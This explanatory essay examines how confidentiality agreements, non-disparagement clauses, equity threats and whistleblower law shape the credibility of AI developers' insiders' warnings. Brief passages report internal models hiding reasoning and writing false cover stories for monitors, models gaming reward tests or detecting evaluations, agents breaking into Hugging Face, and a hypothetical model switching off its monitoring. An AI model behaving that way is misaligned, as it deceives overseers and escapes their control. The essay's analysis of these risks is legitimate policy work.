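# The credibility of AI developers' public warnings under confidentiality obligations

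## Who warns about AI from inside the companies, and what can they know that outsiders cannot?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the public alarm about these models comes from the people who build them, who warn of cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems and even human extinction. These insiders are current or former employees, executives, directors or contractors who have seen information that the company has not published. Almost all of them owe the company some duty of secrecy, and many own part of it. The public therefore relies on people who know more than it does but may not tell everything they know, and who often stand to gain or lose money depending on how the public reacts.

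In November 2026, the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the newest internal models can be safely released. The sources were anonymous, and Mills published no test results. This makes their account difficult to judge, because its credibility depends partly on who they are and what they were able to see.

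### The speakers

AI companies warn about their own technology in official documents. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a long disclosure document called an S-1. The company wrote in it that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers and executives go over every line of such a filing, most of the board signs it, and investors can sue over a serious misstatement or omission. The company therefore has a reason to list every danger it can think of, but also a reason to keep the tone calm, because it is selling shares. Developers also publish system cards, which are technical reports on new models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from April 2025 in which OpenAI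 described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Chief executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI largely decide for themselves what they say publicly. Unlike their employees, they can also decide to publish confidential information, so an executive who leaves out the evidence has usually chosen to. Most of what they stand to lose is tied to the company, and Anthropic names Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Candour may also carry legal risk, because a plaintiff could quote a chief executive's frank remarks about danger. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called it a "public nuisance", according to *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026).

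Current staff sometimes speak under their own names, apparently without anyone's approval. While he worked at OpenAI, the safety researcher Mikita Balesni wrote that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans". His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces both posts. OpenAI dismissed the two men and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The three called the official reason a pretext. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whichever account is right, current employees who speak risk their salary, unearned shares and access to the work.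 Anonymity removes most of that risk, but it prevents listeners from judging the source's position or motives.

Former employees can speak publicly without the company approving their words first. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. But former staff are still bound by confidentiality, may still hold shares, and may want to work in the industry again. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because new models appear every few months.

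Directors speak in public much less often. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to remove Altman from OpenAI in November 2023. They issued a pointed statement about deception and manipulation after he regained his board seat in March 2024, as Transformer recounts in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A director chooses her own words, usually with a lawyer's advice, and risks her reputation and a legal claim that she breached her duty to the company. She can ask for almost any record, but in practice she relies on executives for much of what she knows about the company, and the OpenAI board reportedly removed Altman because it thought he had misled it. Directors are therefore likely to be better witnesses on how a company governs itself than on what its models can do.

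Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its records, usually under contract. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, look at internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Evaluators write their own findings, but they work from material the developer agreed to share, and their terms may give it a say over what they publish. Their main interest is in being invited back. Balesni said he feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied any retreat and said it was finalising contracts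 with outside safety assessors.

### What an insider can know

In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, June 2024), current and former staff wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote for the governor of California from outside the industry, similarly found that the public knows little about how developers gather data, secure their systems and test models before release, or about what happens once people use them.

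Insiders most obviously know more about unreleased models, which an employee may work with for months before the public can try them. Outsiders occasionally get a glimpse of one. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Other mathematicians can check such a proof, but not how the same model behaved in safety tests, because those results stay inside the company.

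Training methods matter because they affect whether a fault can be fixed. It is publicly known that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing a test, a capable model may learn to cheat the test instead. Insiders also know which tests a company used, how often the cheating appeared and what happened when engineers tried to train it away. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outsider who reads this cannot tell whether it happens in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

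Companies also keep logs of incidents, including failures that did no damage outside the company. Unlike the Hugging Face attack, an internal near miss has no outside victim who could report it. Security weaknesses are even easier to keep private, and companies have good reasons not to publicize them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026) that some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

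Insiders can also know who disagreed with whom and what the executives decided. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Outsiders cannot tell from a finished product whether anyone objected to its launch, or why.

Insiders still do not know everything. Large companies divide up their secrets, so a researcher may know one team's results and only rumours about another's. The tests are also limited, because Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. If so, the company's own figures may understate the danger.

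Insiders' forecasts are harder to check than their observations. One researcher told Mills that if companies go on to build models smarter than people, those models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Anyone with access to the logs could confirm or refute the claim that present models hide their reasoning, but the logs can't settle this forecast or Balesni's figure of more than 10%. Insiders do have some advantage in forecasting, since they see the trend in capabilities before others do. But many of them took the job because they already held strong views about where AI was heading, and much of the forecast depends on how governments, courts and rival companies will respond, about which an AI engineer has no special knowledge. Insiders' claims about what a model did last week therefore deserve a good deal of weight, and their estimates of the odds of extinction considerably less.

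### What the contracts cover

Press reports often confuse the relevant legal terms. For instance, the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses "NDA" for a non-disparagement clause. The sentences in the table concern an invented developer called Larkfield.

| Term | Meaning | A sentence it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, or NDA (non-disclosure agreement) | A contract that forbids disclosing non-public information, true or not, flattering or not | "Larkfield's next model failed four of its eleven safety tests." |
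| Non-disparagement clause | A contract term that forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | "Anyone can read Larkfield's safety policy on its website, and I think it is feeble." |
| Vested equity | Company shares or share-like rights that an employee has already earned | "I left because I stopped trusting the chief executive" (where the company can cancel the shares of leavers who criticise it) |
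| Trade secret | Information that has commercial value because it is secret and that the law protects from unauthorised disclosure | "Larkfield's model reasons so well because the team trained it on these exercises, in this order." |

An NDA would also stop the engineer from telling the public that the model had passed all eleven tests. But the company can release good news whenever it likes, so in practice the NDA restricts bad news more. Most of what an NDA covers is not a trade secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders limits trade secrets to information that would help another organisation copy the system, while confidential information includes internal discussions and safety details of no use to a competitor. Learning that the model had failed four tests, for example, would teach a rival very little about how to build it.

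Non-disparagement clauses, by contrast, restrict even opinions about facts that are already public. Some British contracts at Google DeepMind contain one that lasts for life. Andreas Kirsch, a former researcher there, wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Google has told staff that it will not enforce the clause against people who leave. Companies can also put pressure on employees by threatening their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

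### Too mild or too strong?

Some listeners suspect that secrecy makes the warnings too mild. Saunders argues that corporate leaders have an incentive to minimise or silence problems, because problems hurt the company's reputation. A DeepMind employee said that speaking out is often the only way the public learns of harms, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

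Other listeners think self-interest makes the warnings too strong. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may please investors. The company may also hope for regulations that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Farrell reports that President Trump has gone further, calling the threats to humanity a "hoax".

Commentators disagree about the warnings in Anthropic's S-1. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, judged its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings and put their length at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. The word count is weak evidence for either view, because much of any S-1 is legal boilerplate and the quantum-computing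 company Quantinuum ranked second in Mills's comparison, with 50,400 words.

Both suspicions can be correct at once. A junior researcher under an NDA may leave out the worst test result she has seen, while her chief executive, who is raising money, makes the same model sound more formidable than the tests suggest. The same person can also speak openly about one risk and say little about another. Talk of extinction some years off drives away few customers, whereas news of last month's security lapse might drive away several. Altman signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, in a period when, according to Reuters, OpenAI staff were raising concerns internally about the company's security. This suggests that candour about one risk is poor evidence of candour about another, though it does not prove that he exaggerated anything.

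### Sincerity, accuracy and completeness

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield tells an interviewer, "Our next model will be able to break into hospital networks, and we are not ready for it." A reader can ask whether she believes this (sincerity), whether it is true (accuracy) and how much she has left out (completeness). If she watched the model break into a replica of a hospital network nine times out of ten, and her NDA kept her from mentioning it, her warning is an understatement, a public statement that conveys less concern, or less evidence for it, than the speaker has. But the missing fact could also be that the replica's defences were switched off, in which case the omission makes the warning sound stronger than it should.

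Whether a warning is sincere and whether it is correct are separate questions. The engineer may be sincere and still wrong, if the test was a bad one. A salesman of security software might repeat her warning without believing it and turn out to be right. In September 2026 a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The exchange is decent evidence that these beliefs are sincere, since both were describing people they worked with, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct.

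Completeness is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. When the 2024 open letter appeared, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, had made a single specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, which was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Confidentiality agreements may explain why the charges looked so thin, but the signatories may also have had little more to say, and nobody could tell which from the letter alone.

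## What do AI companies' contracts stop people from saying?

How much an insider may publish depends on which documents she signed and when. Frontier developers ask new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement before they start work. Some include a ban on criticism in that agreement, while others have waited to ask for one until people were leaving and had shares to lose. Confidentiality terms and bans on criticism differ in what they forbid and how a company can enforce them, and they silence people most effectively together.

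### The terms one by one

Recruits accept a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, with the job, usually before they have seen anything secret. It generally outlasts their employment and binds them for as long as the company's information stays secret. The company can dismiss a current employee who breaks the agreement, and can ask a court to order a former employee to stop or to pay damages. To do either, it has to find out who disclosed the information. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists a February 2026 disclosure about a tool that OpenAI's security team had built to identify leakers. The tool was a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with company records and work out which employees had seen the information.

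A company can ask someone to sign a non-disparagement clause when she joins or when she leaves. A recruit who signs one gives up the right to criticise a company she hardly knows. Someone who is leaving knows what she would like to say, but she may need the severance pay or shares that the company makes conditional on her signing. The clause often has no end date, and a former employee could breach it just by sharing a critical newspaper article and agreeing with it. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise her, but senior people are more likely to have the bargaining power to get one. A company can sue over a breach, but a lawsuit draws attention to the criticism, so threatening the critic's money may be more effective.

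At most AI start-ups, vested equity is the obvious thing to threaten. Staff at a listed company such as Google can sell their shares on the stock market, but OpenAI was private in 2024, and its staff could normally sell only when the company arranged a sale (a tender offer). OpenAI could therefore hurt a former employee by cancelling her shares or by excluding her from these sales. The sums have since grown. OpenAI's stock pay has averaged roughly $1.5 million per worker, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, from the Czech site CzechCrunch, reports that in October 2025 about 600 current and former staff sold shares in a single tender offer for an average of $11 million each. Exclusion from one such sale could cost a person several times what Kokotajlo risked in 2024. A stock-market listing would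 weaken this threat, since former staff could then sell without the company's help.

Some exit agreements also forbid the signer to reveal that the agreement exists. This ban lasts as long as the rest of the contract and carries the same penalties. The public therefore cannot tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who has agreed not to voice them. The ban also hides the other terms from journalists, lawmakers and future recruits, who might object to them. As a workaround, some commentators have proposed that people post a dated statement that they have signed no agreement they cannot mention, and take it down if they ever sign one.

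Arbitration clauses, which can appear in employment contracts as well as exit agreements, send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court but don't themselves forbid speech. The proceedings are usually closed to the public, with little chance of appeal. The clauses typically cover any later dispute about the contract, however long after the job ended.

Meta, which owns Facebook and also trains AI models, has shown how strictly a company can enforce such a contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Before publication, Meta obtained an arbitration ruling based on an agreement she had signed when she left. The ruling bars her from promoting the book, with penalties of up to $50,000 per breach, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026). At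 the Hay literary festival in May 2026, she sat silently on stage while others discussed her case. Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, said that the terms also covered her "agents", including him, and that Meta had stated in writing that her attendance alone was a breach, according to Geo News' *Sarah Wynn-Williams' lawyer reveals he too is barred* (2026). *Why Emily Maitlis asked the Facebook whistleblower to leave* (Baggs and Maitlis, 2026) describes her walking out of a studio so that an interview about her case could continue.

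Meta disputes the book's claims and says it is entitled to ask that Wynn-Williams observe the ruling. The publisher remains free to sell the book. Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, argued that the truth of her claims was no longer the issue, because a powerful company could use a contract and an arbitrator to suppress discussion either way. Her allegations concern Facebook's dealings with China and its executives' conduct, and have little to do with AI safety, but an AI researcher with a similar exit agreement could end up in the same position.

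### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting the course of AI, and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, and that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The press estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He explained that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet", as AIWI records.

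On 17 May the reporter Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. According to her summary, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement banned signers from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and treated even acknowledging the NDA as a violation. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. AIWI adds that signers also promised not to do anything that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation. A promise that broad could cover even a factual remark about a failed safety test.

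Piper then obtained hundreds of pages of documents that showed how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, although a separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that refusing to sign could affect the employee's equity, and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book." Most people signed, but another former employee hired a lawyer and declined. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers.

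A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, but under this agreement OpenAI only let people keep shares they had already earned. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A corporate lawyer who drafts such agreements was less critical at the time. The lawyer considered a non-disparagement clause a normal condition for employees who receive equity, but objected to the seven-day deadline and to turning a routine release of legal claims into a secret, lifelong ban on criticism.

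OpenAI backed down within days. It contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the first Vox article, and the next day Altman posted that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. But OpenAI had seldom had a reason to take shares back, because almost everyone had signed. His statement therefore shows little about how seriously departing employees should have taken the threat.

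Altman's claim that he "did not know this was happening" is harder to accept. Gizmodo reported that leaked papers indicated he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature, dated April 2023, was on the incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's shares, and those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel the shares or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to staff and said that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but his signature was on a separation letter that spelled out the threat. The signatures do not prove that Altman knew, because executives sometimes sign papers without reading every page. They do show that the terms had reached senior executives, and OpenAI was still sending out similar documents in late April 2024.

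In a memo to former staff, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity and to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the clause was mutual. That exception may have left some of the most senior leavers, who often know the most, under their old restrictions. According to AIWI's case study, more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The gap is weak evidence that the others are still bound, because people released privately had no need to announce it. But anyone OpenAI overlooked might have felt unable to say so.

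Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first days at OpenAI and described himself as "still not completely free to speak". He had preserved his right to give his opinion of the company by refusing the exit agreement, and he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's willingness to behave responsibly. However, he could not publish the internal information that had led him to that view.

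### The Right to Warn letter

An open letter in June 2024 addressed the problem that OpenAI's retreat had left unsolved. Eleven current or former OpenAI employees signed it, along with two from Google DeepMind. The five OpenAI signatories who gave their names (Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) had all left the company. Six others signed anonymously, four of whom still worked there. The DeepMind signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, a researcher there and the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

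The signatories complained that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies they were worried about. The group asked developers to accept four principles:

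- A company should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by touching vested equity.
- It should give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risk publicly, so long as they protect trade secrets.
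- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the principle on criticism in its May memo. The principle on publishing confidential information went much further, because it would let an employee override her NDA. It would also let her decide when the other channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that a disgruntled employee would decide this too early. The signatories tried to meet this objection by making publication a last resort, and they acknowledged the need to protect trade secrets.

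An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to an anonymous staff hotline that had opened two months earlier. Google did not respond to press enquiries. A company hotline meets only part of the letter's request, because the caller may be worried about the people who run it or who choose who runs it.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

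More than two years later, employees discovered that another signatory's company still banned criticism. On 21 October 2026 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned from Google DeepMind that week after three years. She objected to the company's growing role in American and Israeli military projects. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, IBTimes UK reports. She nevertheless said the company's work on military AI made her "ashamed to work at Google", according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

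Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause itself the same day. He had signed it in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement, which may help explain why press reports confuse the clause with the agreement. Kirsch objected that the clause had no exemption for legally protected disclosures. He said he had raised the problem with Google in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

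The two researchers' public statements were mostly opinions about deals the press had already covered. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified uses. He could have formed that view from newspaper reports, so only the non-disparagement clause restricted him from expressing it.

Liguori's interview led current British staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from its terms for new hires. As of early November, Google had not announced any change to existing contracts.

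The promise covers only people who have left, so current employees gain nothing from it until they resign, and new hires still may not disparage Google while they work there. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that promising not to use a clause is different from deleting it. Later managers could decide to enforce it. The employees who protested want Google to amend the old contracts, which would give them legal certainty. Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

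British law voids such a clause where it would block certain kinds of whistleblowing. NDTV reports that one employee doubted Google could enforce the clause at all but thought it would still intimidate people. The clause did not silence Liguori, who had criticised the company to Bloomberg while she still worked there. She complained that management had responded to staff concerns by encouraging them to trust its leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. These two people are poor evidence of how the clause affected others, since colleagues who read it and kept quiet would not appear in any newspaper.

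### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic also put non-disparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements, the contracts a company offers departing staff, often in return for a payment. When people discussed the clauses online in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. According to AIWI, the company now states explicitly that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent whistleblowing about safety. These assurances protect criticism about safety better than other criticism, such as complaints about how Anthropic treats its staff or customers.

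The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers on this point in its AI Safety Index. In the January 2026 edition, which AIWI cites, Anthropic scored ten out of ten for its explicit statement, and OpenAI and Google each scored seven. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI scored zero because neither had publicly disclosed any such protection. The scores are based on what companies have published, so xAI's zero means that outsiders have little idea what its staff may say, not that its contracts are harsh. A good score is also weaker evidence than it appears, since Google scored seven while some of its British researchers were under a lifetime ban on criticism.

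### Why companies want secrecy

Companies have good reasons for requiring some confidentiality. A developer may spend a great deal of money and fail several times before finding a new training method, and a competitor or foreign intelligence service that learned the method from a former employee could skip the failures. Companies also need NDAs because the law generally protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. And some details are dangerous to publish. A researcher who warned the public by publishing the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards on biological weapons would also be showing attackers how to do it.

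A model's architecture, or design, is among the secrets that developers guard most closely. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff from the evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them. It excluded model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak, and some other categories, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. The arrangement suggests that a company can protect its most valuable secrets without treating everything else as equally sensitive, at least when it shares information with an evaluator it has chosen.

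Sometimes, however, the most valuable secret is also the safety concern. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they had warned internally about possible new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. The public can learn very little about such a risk unless someone explains how the design differs from existing ones, which competitors would also like to know.

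These arguments do little to justify non-disparagement clauses, since a statement like "I do not trust the management" is useless to a rival or a spy. Companies can defend the clauses on other grounds. A former employee may hold a grudge or, as Spider's Web notes, may misjudge a risk or not know the whole business context, and privacy rules can stop the employer from answering with details from a personnel file. If a departing employee accepts extra money in exchange for not criticising the company, both sides may be content. This defence is much weaker when the ban lasts for life, or when all the employee gets in return is to keep shares they already own.

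### One concern, three versions

Suppose a safety engineer leaves Larkfield, an invented AI developer, because she believes it released a model too soon. Larkfield states in its public report that it tested the model for nine days. She also knows that the model switched off its monitoring software in 14 of 200 test runs, that a fix reduced this to 3 in 200, and that the chief executive refused the safety team's written request for another month.

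If she had signed no contract, she could publish nearly all of it, though trade-secret law might still stop her from explaining how the repair worked:

"Larkfield tested its new model for nine days. In 14 of 200 runs the model switched off the software that was monitoring it. Engineers got that down to 3 in 200, and the safety team asked in writing for another month. The chief executive said no. I think that was reckless."

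Under an NDA alone, she can use the public report and her own opinion:

"I worked on safety at Larkfield. The company says it tested its new model for nine days. I think that was reckless, and I no longer trust the people who decide when to launch."

This is still a serious accusation, but Larkfield can reply that she has offered no evidence, and the NDA forbids her to produce the evidence she has. The NDA also stops her from mentioning the repair, which counts in the company's favour. A reader who imagines something much worse than 3 runs in 200 will be more alarmed than the facts justify. A cautious lawyer might even advise her to drop the final clause, in case Larkfield argued that it hinted at confidential discussions.

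With a non-disparagement clause added, she could safely publish something like this:

"After three years at Larkfield I am leaving to work on AI safety elsewhere. I am grateful to my colleagues. I hope that the whole industry will allow more time for testing."

All three sentences in her post are true. If her agreement is secret, she isn't allowed to say that a contract prevents her from saying more. A colleague who had no worries about the model and was leaving for a job closer to home could have written the same post.

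## Which disclosures does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish insiders for making certain disclosures, known as protected disclosures, and some also void any agreement that would prevent them. Each law covers only some kinds of disclosure, and legislators designed most of these laws for fraud, pollution and unsafe workplaces.

The law protects an insider only if what she reports, whom she tells and the position she holds all qualify. Most laws require information that points to a breach of the law, though some accept evidence of a serious danger. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. She usually has to tell a manager or a government agency. Very few laws let her go to a newspaper, so a company may be free to dismiss an employee who gives a reporter excellent evidence of a crime. Almost every law covers employees, many cover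 contractors and former staff, and few cover unpaid advisers.

If the company retaliates against an employee for a protected disclosure, she can usually sue or complain to an agency, and she may win back her job or lost pay. But she has to wait months or years for a decision, and she may lose.

### Dangers that break no law

Many warnings about AI do not qualify for legal protection because they describe something that might happen, and building a model that might do harm is rarely illegal. The signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about this. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that a user could trick it into giving extremely effective help with a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, a tester who alerts the government to the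 danger is not reporting a violation.

LawAI considers Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for AI staff, since most frontier developers have their headquarters in the state. It covers employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with power to act. It would not protect her if she reported only the danger. But if the company had lied to customers about the test, it might have broken a consumer-protection law, and she could report the lie.

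The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has legislated one sector at a time, starting with industries such as nuclear energy in 1978, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts. Where no statute applies, courts in many states let workers sue if their dismissal violated a clearly established public policy, but even lawyers can find it hard to predict whether a court will agree that it did. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told a government body.

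The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff at listed companies when they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of the stock-market regulator's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Hiding a model's dangers from investors may be a securities violation, even if the dangers themselves break no law. The act already covers Google's parent company and would cover Anthropic once its shares are listed. An Anthropic engineer who knew that the company had misled investors about a serious test failure could then report the misleading statement under the act.

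### The SEC complaint and trade secrets

Securities law also restricts what companies may put in their contracts. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too, and a company can break it through wording alone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that forbade witnesses in internal investigations to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval, even though the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced.

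OpenAI insiders used this rule in a complaint to the SEC that became public in July 2024. They alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. That reply did not fully answer the complaint, because a contract can let a former employee criticise the company in public and still forbid her to send documents to the government. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have protected only reports about securities violations, which would have done little for a researcher who had evidence that a model was dangerous but none that investors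 had been misled.

Trade-secret law has a similar exception. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An engineer could therefore give a regulator the details of a secret training method if they were evidence of a crime. She would not have this immunity if she sent them to a reporter, or if they showed that the method was dangerous but not illegal. Section 1833(b) does not mention breach of contract, so a company might still try to sue her under her NDA.

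American courts have no single rule for deciding whether an NDA is enforceable against a whistleblower. They generally let adults sign away their rights, but they sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that would harm the public interest. LawAI points out that an NDA can deter employees even when a court might well refuse to enforce it, because they have to decide whether to speak before any judge has looked at it. A statute that expressly overrides contracts therefore helps them more than a good chance of winning in court.

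### California's SB 53

California filled part of this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. According to FindLaw's text of the law, a frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain matters to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's own safety rules or that its work, even if it breaks no law, creates a "catastrophic risk" that puts the public in specific and substantial danger.

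A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI objected that an earlier draft didn't cover a model that was extremely good at helping terrorists build conventional explosives, and the final list doesn't cover one either. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves, one at a time, would probably not qualify either, because the harm would not occur in a single incident.

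Few employees can use the provision on danger. It covers only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of this definition of a covered employee ambiguous. A safety tester is almost certainly covered, but an engineer who trains models and happens to notice alarming behaviour may not be. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* explains that other employees can still use section 1102.5 to report that the company has broken SB 53, for instance by making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

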